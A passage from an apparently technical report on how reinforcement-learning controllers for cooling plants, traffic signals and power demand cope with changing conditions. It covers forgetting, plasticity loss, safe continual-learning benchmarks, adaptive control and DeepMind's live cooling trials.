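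The harm from a change also depends on how engineers trained the policy. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares simulated traffic-signal controllers trained with different rewards. When noisy sensing replaced perfect measurements, the controllers rewarded for short waits or for balanced traffic on either side of the junction performed much worse. In medium traffic, the controller rewarded for average speed performed less than 10% worse.

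### Change, hidden variables and simulator mismatch

A plant can appear to change when its control policy lacks a measurement. For example, a cooling policy may have no humidity sensor. On humid evenings the cooling tower rejects less heat, so the same action leaves the water warmer than on a drier evening. The plant still responds the same way to any given combination of temperature, humidity and action, so adding a humidity sensor would solve the problem.

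A controller that remembers past measurements can sometimes do without the sensor. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give the example of a robot that measures the speed of its joints but not their angles. Its controller can recover the angles by adding up the past speeds. Similarly, a cooling policy that receives the last few hours of data might infer the humidity from how the water responded.

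In principle, engineers could describe any change as a hidden variable. The thickness of the scale in a condenser, for example, is part of the plant's state. In practice, it is more useful to distinguish changes by whether training covered the variable's present range. If it did, and the controller could have measured or inferred the variable, the fault lies in the policy's inputs. If it did not, a new sensor will only show that conditions are unfamiliar.

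Simulator mismatch differs from both because the plant never behaved like the simulator. The timing of a shortfall offers some evidence about its cause. A shortfall in the first week suggests mismatch, one that comes and goes with the weather suggests a missing measurement, and one that appears after a year of good results suggests change. But if the simulator is wrong only about extreme heat, the mismatch will stay hidden until the first heatwave and then look like a change in the plant.

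### A valve that becomes too strong

A one-variable example shows how a frozen policy can go from good to dangerous. Let x be the deviation of a water temperature from its set point, in °C, and u the movement of a valve. At each step,

x′ = 1.1x + bu.

Without control, the deviation grows by 10% per step. The number b is the effect of the valve, and it equals 1 when engineers train the policy. The frozen policy is u = −x, so

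x′ = (1.1 − b)x.

Deviations shrink if the factor in brackets has a size below 1. If the factor is negative, the temperature overshoots the set point at every step. The last column below gives the variance of x when random disturbances of constant size keep pushing the temperature, as a multiple of the variance of the disturbances.

| b | Factor | A 1 °C deviation after ten steps | Variance of x |
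|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | practically 0 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.0001 °C | 1.19 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.35 °C | 5.3 |
| 2.05 | −0.95 | 0.60 °C | 10.3 |
| 2.2 | −1.1 | 2.6 °C and growing | no limit |

At b = 2, the temperature swings up and down and settles slowly. At b = 2.2, the swings grow until the valve reaches the end of its travel or a protection system acts.

The policy works for any b between 0.1 and 2.1, so feedback can compensate for a large change without any learning. This may be why the policy on the ENEOS column still worked on a modified plant. However, performance is a poor indicator of how close b is to the limit. A 50% rise in b increases the variance by less than a fifth, and a rise from 1 to 1.1 slightly reduces it.

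With many variables, the factor becomes a matrix. Vernade and colleagues write it as A + BK, where A and B describe the plant and K describes the policy. Stability therefore depends on both the plant and the policy, so a test of the policy on last year's plant does not establish that it will be stable on this year's.

If engineers know b, they can easily correct the policy by setting u = −(1.1/b)x, which removes a deviation in one step. At b = 2.2, this halves the policy's response. They could estimate b from operating data, but at b = 1 the valve movements have about as much effect as the random disturbances, so a single step gives almost no information about b. Averaging over 100 steps reduces the standard error to about 0.1, provided b stays constant.

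The log is also limited because u always equals −x, so engineers can estimate only the difference 1.1 − b from it. If the plant's own growth factor might have changed too, they cannot separate the two causes without moving the valve in some other way. Control theorists call the general requirement persistent excitation, which means that the inputs must vary enough to identify the unknown parameters. Vernade and colleagues note that this can conflict with keeping the plant steady.

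### Halved friction in a simulated robot

Vernade and colleagues also tested a frozen neural-network policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained the policy for a million steps with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then froze it. After another 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in all six joints, "as might occur after lubrication". The robot's performance dropped sharply because the policy still applied torques suited to the original damping. Maintenance that improves a machine can therefore make a fixed controller perform worse.

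They then split the task between a frozen policy, which chose the joint angles, and a simple feedback controller below it, which chose the torques needed to reach them. Performance after the change was only slightly better when the lower controller's gains were fixed. When the lower controller instead adjusted a gain to restore the joints' earlier behaviour, the robot ran well again with the same frozen policy.

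This arrangement resembles a plant in which a learned policy sends set points to conventional loops, and suggests that some changes are best handled in the lower layer. But the test was favourable, because Vernade and colleagues knew that only the damping would change and let the controller adjust only the gain that compensates for it. They also needed a very small adjustment rate to avoid instability, and modified the method in a way that gave up its theoretical guarantees. An adaptive loop would not help if the change made the policy's set points wrong, as a new tariff might.

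### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

To compare methods for changing environments, theorists need to measure both the amount of change and the loss it causes. The usual model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions with fixed transition probabilities and rewards. In the non-stationary version defined by Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, the process runs for T rounds of H steps each. Each round t has its own transition probabilities P and rewards r, which also depend on the step h:

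P_t,h(s′ | s, a) and r_t,h(s, a).

For a cooling plant, a round might be a day of 288 five-minute steps.

Let f_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π in round t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, measure change in two ways. L is one more than the number of times the environment changes. The variation budget Δ adds up the sizes of the changes, in its simplest form as

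Δ = Σ max_π |f_t+1(π) − f_t(π)|.

The loss is the *dynamic regret*, the gap between the learner's reward and that of the best policy for each round:

dynamic regret = Σ [max_π f_t(π) − f_t(π_t)],

where π_t is the policy the learner uses in round t. A frozen policy can accumulate it without limit after a single change. If a new tariff leaves the policy 0.1 short of the best available every day, its dynamic regret grows by 0.1 a day for as long as it runs.

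A learner can do better. Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, has a dynamic regret of at most about

min{√(LT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T},

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this rate in general, even if it knows L and Δ in advance. MASTER does not need to know them when every round starts afresh. For a process that runs on without resets, as most plants do, it needs some extra information to achieve the same rate.

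To see where the first term comes from, suppose the plant changes every n rounds and rewards also vary at random. Distinguishing two policies whose average rewards differ by ε takes roughly 1/ε² rounds. The learner therefore cannot detect differences smaller than about 1/√n before the next change, and may lose that much in every round. Over T rounds the loss is T/√n, which equals √(LT) because L is about T/n. The average loss per round is √(L/T), so it doubles if the plant changes four times as often.

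When change is fast enough, no method can make the average loss small. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides which of two configurations earns 1 that day and which earns 0, and operators learn the result in the evening. The best sequence of policies earns 1 every day. Any learner earns 0.5 on average, however long it runs, because yesterday's data, though accurate, don't help predict today's toss. A sensor that revealed the result each morning would eliminate the loss. Where such a measurement is possible, it can reduce the loss more than any improvement in learning.

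Slower change can have the same effect if it never stops. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) point out in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that if every round brings at least some minimum amount of change, Δ grows in proportion to T. The best achievable regret then also grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never approaches zero.

MASTER restarts learning when either of two tests detects a change, but Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that neither test can trigger unless the total number of rounds, T, is at least 1.24 billion. At five minutes per round, that is about 11,800 years. With its constants and logarithms included, the bound on regret stays above the largest possible loss until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. In their simulations of a simpler problem with only one state, methods that used standard statistical tests for change consistently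 did better than MASTER. The theory is a sound guide to how loss grows with the rate of change, but it is not enough to certify a controller over the life of a plant.

### The cost of updating after a small change

Regret bounds concern how much data a learner needs, while Papadimitriou and Peng study how much computation it needs, even when it knows exactly what has changed. They consider the smallest possible change, which moves some probability from one next state to another, for one action in one state. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that updating an estimate of the best achievable value takes time nearly proportional to S × A × H per change in the worst case, averaged over a long series of changes. That is close to the size of the whole problem, which can be very large, since ten measurements with ten levels each already give ten billion states.

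The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems. The underlying reason is that one altered transition can change the value of every state that leads to it, and therefore which action is best in those states.

This is a worst-case result for a specially constructed process, and a real plant may be much easier to handle. In a well-damped cooling loop, for example, the effects of a small change may stay local. Still, the result suggests that a small change in the equipment may sometimes need more than a small correction to the policy. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting the learning may be better than updating the existing policy. They also show that adding a new action is much easier to handle if all existing actions stay the same. By that reasoning, adding a chiller is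 a simpler change than modifying one.

### How change creates a local optimum

Change can also make a globally optimal policy only locally optimal. In the two-chiller plant, configuration A gives a reward of 1 per step, and each switching step carries a penalty of 3. Suppose B gives a reward of only 1.02 per step when engineers train the policy. Switching to B and staying there is then worth −3 + 0.99 × 102 = 97.98, less than the 100 from staying in A. The policy stays in A, which is globally optimal under these rewards.

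Over the next year, a new tariff and cooler weather gradually raise B's reward to 1.2. Once it passes about 1.04, moving to B becomes worthwhile, and at 1.2 the policy is stuck at the local optimum described in the previous section. The plant's data don't show this, because the reward in A is still exactly 1.

A learner can detect when its own policy gets worse, because its reward falls short of its estimate, but it will probably miss a once-inferior policy becoming the best, because it rarely tries such policies. Wei and Luo identify this asymmetry as a central difficulty. Their algorithm, MASTER, therefore starts fresh copies of the learner at random times and for various durations. If a fresh copy receives more reward than the older estimates allow, the environment must have changed.

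For the two-chiller plant, a scheduled trial of B would serve the same purpose. If reward has a standard deviation of 1 per step, about 120 steps (ten hours) are enough for the difference between 1.02 and 1.2 to reach twice its standard error. If B has not improved, the trial loses 8 in reward from the two switches and gains 2.4 from running in B, a net loss of 5.6. If B has improved and nobody finds out, the plant forgoes about 1,700 in reward a month. A monthly trial is clearly worthwhile here, though on a real plant operators might have good reason to avoid B.

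Even when operators notice a change, the controller may not escape a local optimum. Suppose instead that the large chiller fouls until A yields only 0.5, while B yields 1.2. The operators see the fall and retrain from the existing policy. Staying in A is now worth 50, but switching to B once and immediately switching back is worth only 43, so training still leaves the policy in A. Starting some simulated episodes in B would help here too.

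### When users respond to the controller

In the examples so far, the plant would have changed whatever the controller did. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this passive change from active change, which the learner's behaviour causes, and from mixtures of the two. Active change is common in infrastructure because people and other machines react to prices, signals and queues.

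*Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) simulates households that each use a battery to buy power when it is cheap. A controller charges the battery whenever the price is below a threshold, which rises as the battery empties. When tuned to minimise one household's bill, this rule cut average costs by more than three-quarters with a 40 kWh battery.

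But every household responds to the same price, so they all charge at once. In the simulations, the total load never exceeded twice its average without batteries, but often reached its maximum with them. That maximum is about five times average demand if each household draws 2 kW for charging and 0.5 kW for ordinary use. The peaks tend to come when the price falls after a long period of high prices, because by then all the batteries are empty.

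These controllers follow fixed rules, and the simulated price does not react to demand, although a real market price would. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) describes how a mass shift to cheap hours raises demand, brings expensive generators into use and increases overall costs. The paper notes that some earlier studies assume prices are independent of demand to keep the environment stationary. A policy trained under that assumption may work well when one household uses it but badly when a whole town does, and the simulator would not show this drop in performance.

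Measurements from real homes confirm that synchronised loads cause peaks. In *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018), researchers temporarily held back a group of heat pumps to reduce demand. When they released all the pumps at once, the load rebounded to 64.8 kW as the pumps made up for lost heating. Releasing them one after another kept the rebound below 32.6 kW. The experiment did not involve a learned policy.

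A learned controller can cause the same problem. *MARL-iDR* (2023) trained policies that pay simulated households to use less power at peak times. On one July day, the policies reduced the original peak of 102.7 kW, but a second peak of 90.7 kW, still above the target, followed at around 19:00. The policies had stopped offering payments once the original peak was over. A simpler baseline that took only the present into account avoided the rebound.

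### Several controllers learning at once

When neighbouring controllers all learn, each one is part of the others' environment. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, expresses this by averaging over the neighbour's behaviour. If the neighbour takes action c in state s with probability π_e(c | s) during episode e, the first controller faces the transition probabilities

P_e(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c P(s′ | s, a, c) π_e(c | s).

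The physical system P is fixed, but P_e changes whenever the neighbour updates its policy. For instance, an upstream traffic signal might release a group of cars in the next ten seconds with probability 0.8 before an update and 0.3 after it. The downstream signal then faces a different arrival pattern, although the road and the number of drivers are the same.

The neighbour's policy changes therefore count against a variation budget, and smaller updates use it up more slowly. Malenfant proves that, under certain conditions, a pattern of behaviour common to a controller's successful runs stays common for at least a number of episodes proportional to 1/η, where η is the neighbour's learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubles the guaranteed period. His experiments use small test problems rather than infrastructure.

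Kwesiga, Vishnoi and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, tested learned controllers at two simulated intersections 1,600 feet apart. Each controller could change the signals at its intersection to help an approaching bus. In one version, the two controllers learned independently. In the other, they learned together, with a shared reward and a joint value function equal to the sum of their individual value functions, but still acted separately after training.

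The independent and joint controllers both reached an average bus delay of about 25 seconds in training. The independent controllers took about 200 episodes, compared with 800 for the joint ones, but their results kept fluctuating considerably. The joint controllers' results were much steadier, even though each point on their training curve averaged only about 4 buses instead of 16. In tests, the independent controllers reduced bus travel time through both intersections by 22%, and the joint ones by 27%.

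The five-percentage-point difference cannot be attributed to independent learning alone, because the joint controllers also had a different reward and the second intersection began to prepare as soon as a bus approached the first. The fluctuation is more direct evidence of the harm from independent learning, and it adds to the risk of freezing a bad version of a controller.

Controllers cannot always learn together. *MERLIN* (2023) gives each building's battery its own isolated policy. This protects the occupants' privacy, but the paper acknowledges that it may move the peak in demand instead of reducing it. Simultaneous learning can also work well. *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022) reports that travel times and queues both fell when simulated drivers learned their routes while 32 traffic signals learned their timings.

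Freezing every policy stops this source of change only until someone replaces one. If a city retrains the signal controller at one junction, the frozen policies at neighbouring junctions will have to handle traffic that nobody tested them on, so the city would need to retest those junctions too.

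## What happens when the controller keeps learning

When the plant changes, operators of a frozen policy must either accept worse performance or replace the policy. A controller that keeps learning can adapt to the change, but it is then no longer running the policy that engineers tested. Replacing the policy on a schedule, as DeepMind did daily in two live cooling trials, is a compromise between freezing it and letting it learn continuously.

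When the effect b of the valve from the previous section rises to 2.2, the frozen policy u = −x makes every deviation 10% larger at each step. A learner could instead use u = −kx and adjust k. The temperature is stable when bk lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so the learner has to bring k below about 0.95. If that takes five steps, a deviation of 1 °C grows to 1.6 °C in the meantime. If it takes 20 steps, the deviation reaches 6.7 °C. Even with the original valve, the learner would destabilise the plant if misleading data led it to raise k above 2.1.

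Adaptation carries risk at every stage. At first, the old policy controls a plant it no longer suits. The learner may then have to explore to find out what has changed. Over time, the network may also lose old skills or its ability to learn new ones.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training under new conditions ruins a network's performance under old ones. A policy with two parameters is enough to show how. Let

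set point = θ₁ + θ₂h,

where h is 0 in dry winter weather and 1 in humid summer weather. The best chilled-water set point is 10 °C in winter and 7 °C in summer. Winter training gives θ₁ = 10 and leaves θ₂ at its starting value of 0. In summer the output is then 3 °C too high. Both parameters affect the summer output equally, so gradient training lowers each by 1.5, to 8.5 and −1.5. The summer set point is now correct, but the next winter starts at 8.5 °C instead of 10 °C, and the chillers waste electricity.

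The summer data don't show this, because h is always 1 in them. A policy with θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = −3 would be right in both seasons, but any values of θ₁ and θ₂ that add up to 7 fit the summer data equally well.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) steers training toward the better answer by penalising changes to parameters that mattered under earlier conditions:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

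Here L_new is the training loss under the new conditions, θ* holds the parameters stored at the end of the earlier training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the importance of parameter i. It is the average of

(∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θᵢ)²

over states and actions recorded under the earlier conditions. A parameter is important if a small change in it would noticeably alter the probability of those actions.

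If exploration in the example varies the set point with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the winter data give F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0, because θ₂ has no effect when h is 0. The penalty keeps θ₁ near 10 but lets θ₂ change, so summer training ends with θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = −3.

Real networks rarely have parameters that go unused for a season. Each new set of protected conditions adds another penalty, which makes later learning harder. Forgetting does harm only if the old conditions return, and EWC can protect behaviour that engineers would rather lose. If a new chiller lowers the best winter set point to 8 °C, with a loss of ½(θ₁ − 8)², then training with λ = 9 stops at 9.8 °C, a tenth of the way to the new optimum.

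### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers what it learned before. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of two-class problems of constant difficulty. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early problems. By the 2,000th problem, they did little better than a linear model, and sometimes worse.

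They found the same decline in a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. A controller that keeps learning can also get worse in a plant that never changes. With constant friction, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

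One cause is that a common type of network unit can become permanently inactive. The unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If training changes the weights so that z is negative for every input, the output is always 0. The gradient is then 0 too, so further training cannot reactivate the unit. Most units in the robot's network went dormant, while the remaining weights kept growing. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a tiny fraction of little-used units new random weights at each step. Together with a mild penalty on large weights, it largely kept the robot able to adapt.

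Resetting units can itself upset a policy, because it changes the network abruptly. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, therefore move a unit's incoming weights only part of the way toward fresh random values w₀:

w ← (1 − r)w + rw₀,

with a larger r for units that contribute less to learning. They trained a similar robot for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. Theirs was the only method with no lasting collapse in any of 15 runs, where a collapse meant a fall of at least 8,000 in return for at least 4 million steps. With a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods also had none. With a threshold of 4,000, every full-reset method collapsed in more than 40% of runs and the partial resets still never did.

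Methods that preserve a controller's plasticity, its ability to keep learning, often make it forget more. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with three variants designed to preserve plasticity, and each variant forgot more than PPO in over half of 18 settings. Evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of a policy and move toward the successful ones, balanced learning and forgetting best. They significantly beat every reinforcement-learning method in eight settings. But they need more data, and on a live plant, testing each altered copy would mean another experiment on the equipment. Evolution strategies also learned less than PPO on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, where good policies are finely tuned.

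Gradual change may do less damage than abrupt change. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, repeatedly gave a network new random labels for the same images. After 50 abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to chance. When each change took place in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. By analogy, scale that builds up in a condenser may harm a learning controller less than a series of equipment replacements, though they tested image and text models, not controllers.

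Restricting exploration, as operators of live plants usually must, may worsen plasticity loss. PPO often draws its actions from a normal distribution whose mean μ comes from the network and whose standard deviation σ sets how widely it explores. The gradient of the log-probability of an action a is then (a − μ)/σ² times the gradient of μ. Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, this gradient grows as 1/σ when σ shrinks. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove under some technical conditions that PPO's gradients grow at least this fast, and that the curvature of its objective grows as 1/σ². They propose that the collapse of σ is a main contributor to plasticity loss in PPO.

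If engineers cut exploration around a temperature set point from 1 °C to 0.1 °C, the gradients would grow about tenfold and the curvature about a hundredfold. A learning rate that had worked well could then be far too large. Grieco and colleagues' analysis suggests reducing it in proportion to σ², the square of the exploration size, so an operator who allows only very small exploratory changes may have to accept very slow learning.

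Preserving plasticity does not remove every cause of failure. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that random noise speeds up plasticity loss but that unstable value estimates are the main cause of failure in the hardest settings.

### The Vanderbilt benchmark

Research on forgetting usually ignores safety, and research on safe learning usually assumes an unchanging environment. A group at Vanderbilt University tested both together. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, built three simulated robot benchmarks:

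- HalfCheetah runs as far as it can but incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 3.21 m/s. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets it back.
- A four-legged "ant" has a limit of 2.62 m/s and loses its two front or two back legs.
- A robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. The task changes every 2 million steps.

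All the changes are abrupt, and their timing is available to the learner. The safety limits are soft, so a violation adds to the cost but does not end the run. Coursey and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds and measured final reward, forgetting and total cost. Final reward is the average over the last 20 episodes of each task, except for the arm, where they used the success rate. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by the range of rewards. Total cost is the sum of the violations during training, divided by the number of visits.

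They compared eight methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep expected cost below a limit at each update, and CPPO-PID adjusts a penalty on cost as training proceeds. Safe EWC, their own proposal, combines PPO and EWC and replaces the reward r with r − 5C, where C is the cost. These are the main results for HalfCheetah, with standard deviations for cost:

| Method | Final reward | Normalized forgetting | Total cost |
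|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |

PPO earned the most reward by breaking the speed limit. CPO's safety cost was 93% lower than PPO's, but it forgot more than twice as much. Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost and little forgetting, but its cost varied so much that five runs are too few to show an advantage over CPO.

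It is also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding EWC to PPO left forgetting at 0.242, and the improvement appeared only when the reward included the cost penalty. Coursey and colleagues did not test that penalty without EWC. When they moved it from the reward to the training loss, all the results were identical to those of EWC without the penalty, probably because a recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient.

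On the ant, Safe EWC again had the lowest cost, 312 compared with 886 for CPO and 9,181 for PPO. Its forgetting was 0.051, slightly worse than PPO's 0.022. Most methods were still improving late in the sequence, which kept forgetting scores low.

The robot arm showed a harder conflict between completing tasks and keeping cost low. PPO completed 89% of its tasks at a cost of about 112,000. CPO completed 85% at about 69,000, Safe EWC 14% at about 25,000, and CPPO-PID 1% at about 18,000. Low cost is not an achievement on its own, because an arm that hardly moves seldom tips a mug.

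The timing of the violations matters as much as their total. When the arm's task changed from the faucet to the button, CPO's violations jumped, although the mug and the rule about it stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. If a plant behaved like this, its yearly total could look acceptable even if most of the violations fell in the days after each change.

Coursey and colleagues also tried weakening EWC's protection for behaviour that had incurred costs, so that training could change it more easily. This lets the network forget unsafe actions but does not teach it safe ones, and the cost on HalfCheetah was still 6,294.

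### What these robot tests leave open

The known change points help EWC a great deal, because it has to store θ* and F before new conditions arrive. When a thermometer drifts, the change point isn't known in advance. A drift alarm could supply one, but if the alarm came late, EWC would store and protect parameters already fitted to false readings. Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to need less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

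The speed limits also make slow adaptation look safer than it would be in a plant. A robot that has not yet learned to run on a damaged leg moves slowly and so stays within the limit, but a cooling policy that has not yet learned to handle a new hall of servers may let the hall overheat.

Benchmarks also differ from plants in time scale. At one decision every five minutes, the million steps that HalfCheetah spends in each condition would take nine and a half years, and the 3 million steps before Dohare and colleagues' robot began to fail would take more than 28. A controller that learned only from live data might never reach that point, but one that also trained in a simulator could reach it within hours. Benchmarks help identify how learners fail, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a plant.

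### Replay and policies generated for new conditions

Replay reduces forgetting by mixing stored data with new data. In the two-season example, keeping some winter records in the summer training would rule out every answer except 10 and −3. Coursey and colleagues added replay to PPO, storing up to 5 million past steps and drawing half of each training batch from them. On the HalfCheetah benchmark, the controller forgot little but also learned little, earning less than a quarter of the reward of PPO without replay. PPO is designed to learn from data collected by its current policy, so this may be a poor test of replay with other algorithms. On the other two benchmarks, the program ran out of memory.

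Storage should be less of a problem for a cooling plant, which makes far fewer decisions. Choosing which records to keep is harder. Last winter's data are valuable if nothing but the weather has changed, but misleading if a contractor has since replaced the valve.

Another option is to prepare for new conditions in advance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *DCoPilot* for simulated data-centre cooling, using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. They train separate policies for a range of combinations of heat load and contractual limits on temperature or humidity, and record what each policy does. The hypernetwork then learns to produce a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour for each combination. When an operator enters a new combination, the hypernetwork produces a policy immediately, without further training.

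In a simulated run of 40 days, the temperature limits changed on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. A conventional agent needed ten days of retraining after each change, during which it kept using its outdated policy and average violations reached 4 °C. With the generated policies, violations stayed below 0.1 °C. The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of retraining, because operators plan both kinds of change and could train a replacement in the simulator beforehand.

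DCoPilot can only interpolate between the conditions in its training set. It can handle a server count between two in that set, but not a new type of chiller, and a wrong description of the plant would produce a policy for the wrong plant. It helps with safety because engineers can generate and test policies from across the whole range of conditions before any goes live.

### Admitting an update only if old successes survive

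Engineers can also let learning continue but check each update before it takes control. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, apply a strict version of this check to simulated humanoid robots. They keep the original policy frozen, and when a push makes the robot fail, they search for a correction that would have prevented the failure. An entry rule determines when the correction applies, and it must not activate in any state recorded during the protected successful runs. They accept the update only if the robot now recovers on its own and every protected run replays exactly as before.

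This provably preserves old behaviour. If the entry rule stays off throughout a run, the controller takes the same action as before in the first state, so it reaches the same next state, and the same holds at every later step. Freezing the old parameters alone would not be enough, because a new correction could still take over in situations that the old policy handled well.

Across 192 new tests, the updates added 62 recoveries and lost none of the original policy's successes. Removing the restriction on the entry rules added 33 recoveries, but it lost 11 others and stopped eight protected runs from finishing. Keeping the restriction means giving up those 33 recoveries, which may be too many for a robot but may well be worthwhile for a plant, where operators already depend on what works.

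The proof assumes a deterministic simulator and an unchanged machine. No plant gets the same weather twice, so engineers would have to replay stored days in a simulator and accept small differences, and the exact guarantee would no longer hold. After an equipment change, someone must decide which successes recorded on the old equipment still count. The rule also does not cover states outside the protected runs. In two repeat experiments, learning stalled after the first update because the procedure could not repair harm caused by an earlier correction.

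### Speed of adaptation as a safety limit

A learner that would eventually adapt may still be unsafe if the plant changes faster than it can follow. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a ratio,

ρ = A/C.

A is the size of the change that a forecasting network expects in the near future. C is the size of change from which the learner has recovered in past runs, within a set time and with few enough violations. When ρ exceeds 1, the permitted risk of an action falls from τ₀ to

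τ = τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1).

For example, with τ₀ = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, a ratio of 1.5 halves the permitted risk to 0.1. If the policy's action exceeds the limit, a guard replaces it with the lowest-risk permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on simulated highway merging with ten random seeds. The method mainly reduced violations in short periods around changes in traffic, when a learner is most vulnerable. However, the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at each step, so each pattern lasted only two steps on average, whereas a plant may go months between changes. The method also depends on forecasts, so it cannot prepare for a sensor that breaks without warning. C can also go out of date, because a learner that loses plasticity recovers more slowly than its past runs suggest. The idea may be most useful for planned work, where operators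 could tighten the limits before a contractor changes the valve.

### What adaptive control guarantees

Control engineers have a much older method for changing plants. An adaptive controller has a fixed form with a few adjustable numbers, which it corrects as it runs. Suppose a temperature deviation x follows

dx/dt = ax + u,

where a is an unknown constant. The controller uses u = −kx and raises k at the rate dk/dt = gx², where g is a positive constant. To see why this works, let k* = a + 1 and

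V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

Then

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x².

V never rises, and it keeps falling until x reaches zero, whatever the value of a. The proof also gives a limit on the deviation x during adaptation, because x²/2 cannot exceed the starting value of V. If a = 1, g = 1, x starts at 1 °C and k starts at 0, the deviation cannot exceed about 2.24 °C. None of the neural-network methods above provides such a limit.

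The guarantee assumes that the equation is right, that a is constant, that u acts at once and in a known direction, that the valve never reaches the end of its travel, and that the sensor has no noise. With a noisy sensor, k rises for as long as the controller runs, because a square is never negative. If the valve also responds with a slight delay, k eventually becomes large enough to make the temperature unstable. Engineers can pause the adjustment when x is small, but then the guarantee is only that x stays near zero.

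As Coursey and colleagues point out, traditional adaptive control needs a known model structure and often assumes that the unknown part is linear. Newer versions estimate the plant's behaviour from data but typically have to relearn conditions that recur. This matters less than it would for a neural network, because one or two numbers take little time to relearn.

Adaptive control suits a valve that gradually becomes stronger, because an engineer can specify in advance what may change. It does not help with a new tariff, because the tariff creates no error for the controller to correct.

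## Two live trials of a cooling controller retrained every day

An adaptive loop corrects errors, but many savings in a cooling plant come from choices that produce no error for it to correct, such as how to divide the work between a chiller and a cooling tower. DeepMind's BCOOLER learned such choices on two real plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

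These results are historical. One trial ran from July to November 2021, while the engineers were still fixing the software. The paper remains useful because it documents a model that learned too little from the old controller's data and a plant that kept changing.

### One five-minute decision

Every five minutes, BCOOLER received 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow rates and which equipment was on. It then had about a minute to choose an action with 12 parts, such as the water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. No network mapped the measurements directly to an action. The policy was a search that used a learned value function:

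1. The program listed possible actions, most of them close to the current settings. Even a coarse grid gives about 10 million combinations, but 59 fixed rules on permitted actions cut the list to about 100,000.
2. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value of 24 measurements that had limits. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so they tended to disagree where data were scarce.
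3. The program removed every candidate whose predicted measurements came too close to a limit. It added the networks' standard deviation to their average prediction, so greater disagreement required a wider margin.
4. From the rest, it usually chose the action with the lowest sum of predicted power and standard deviation.

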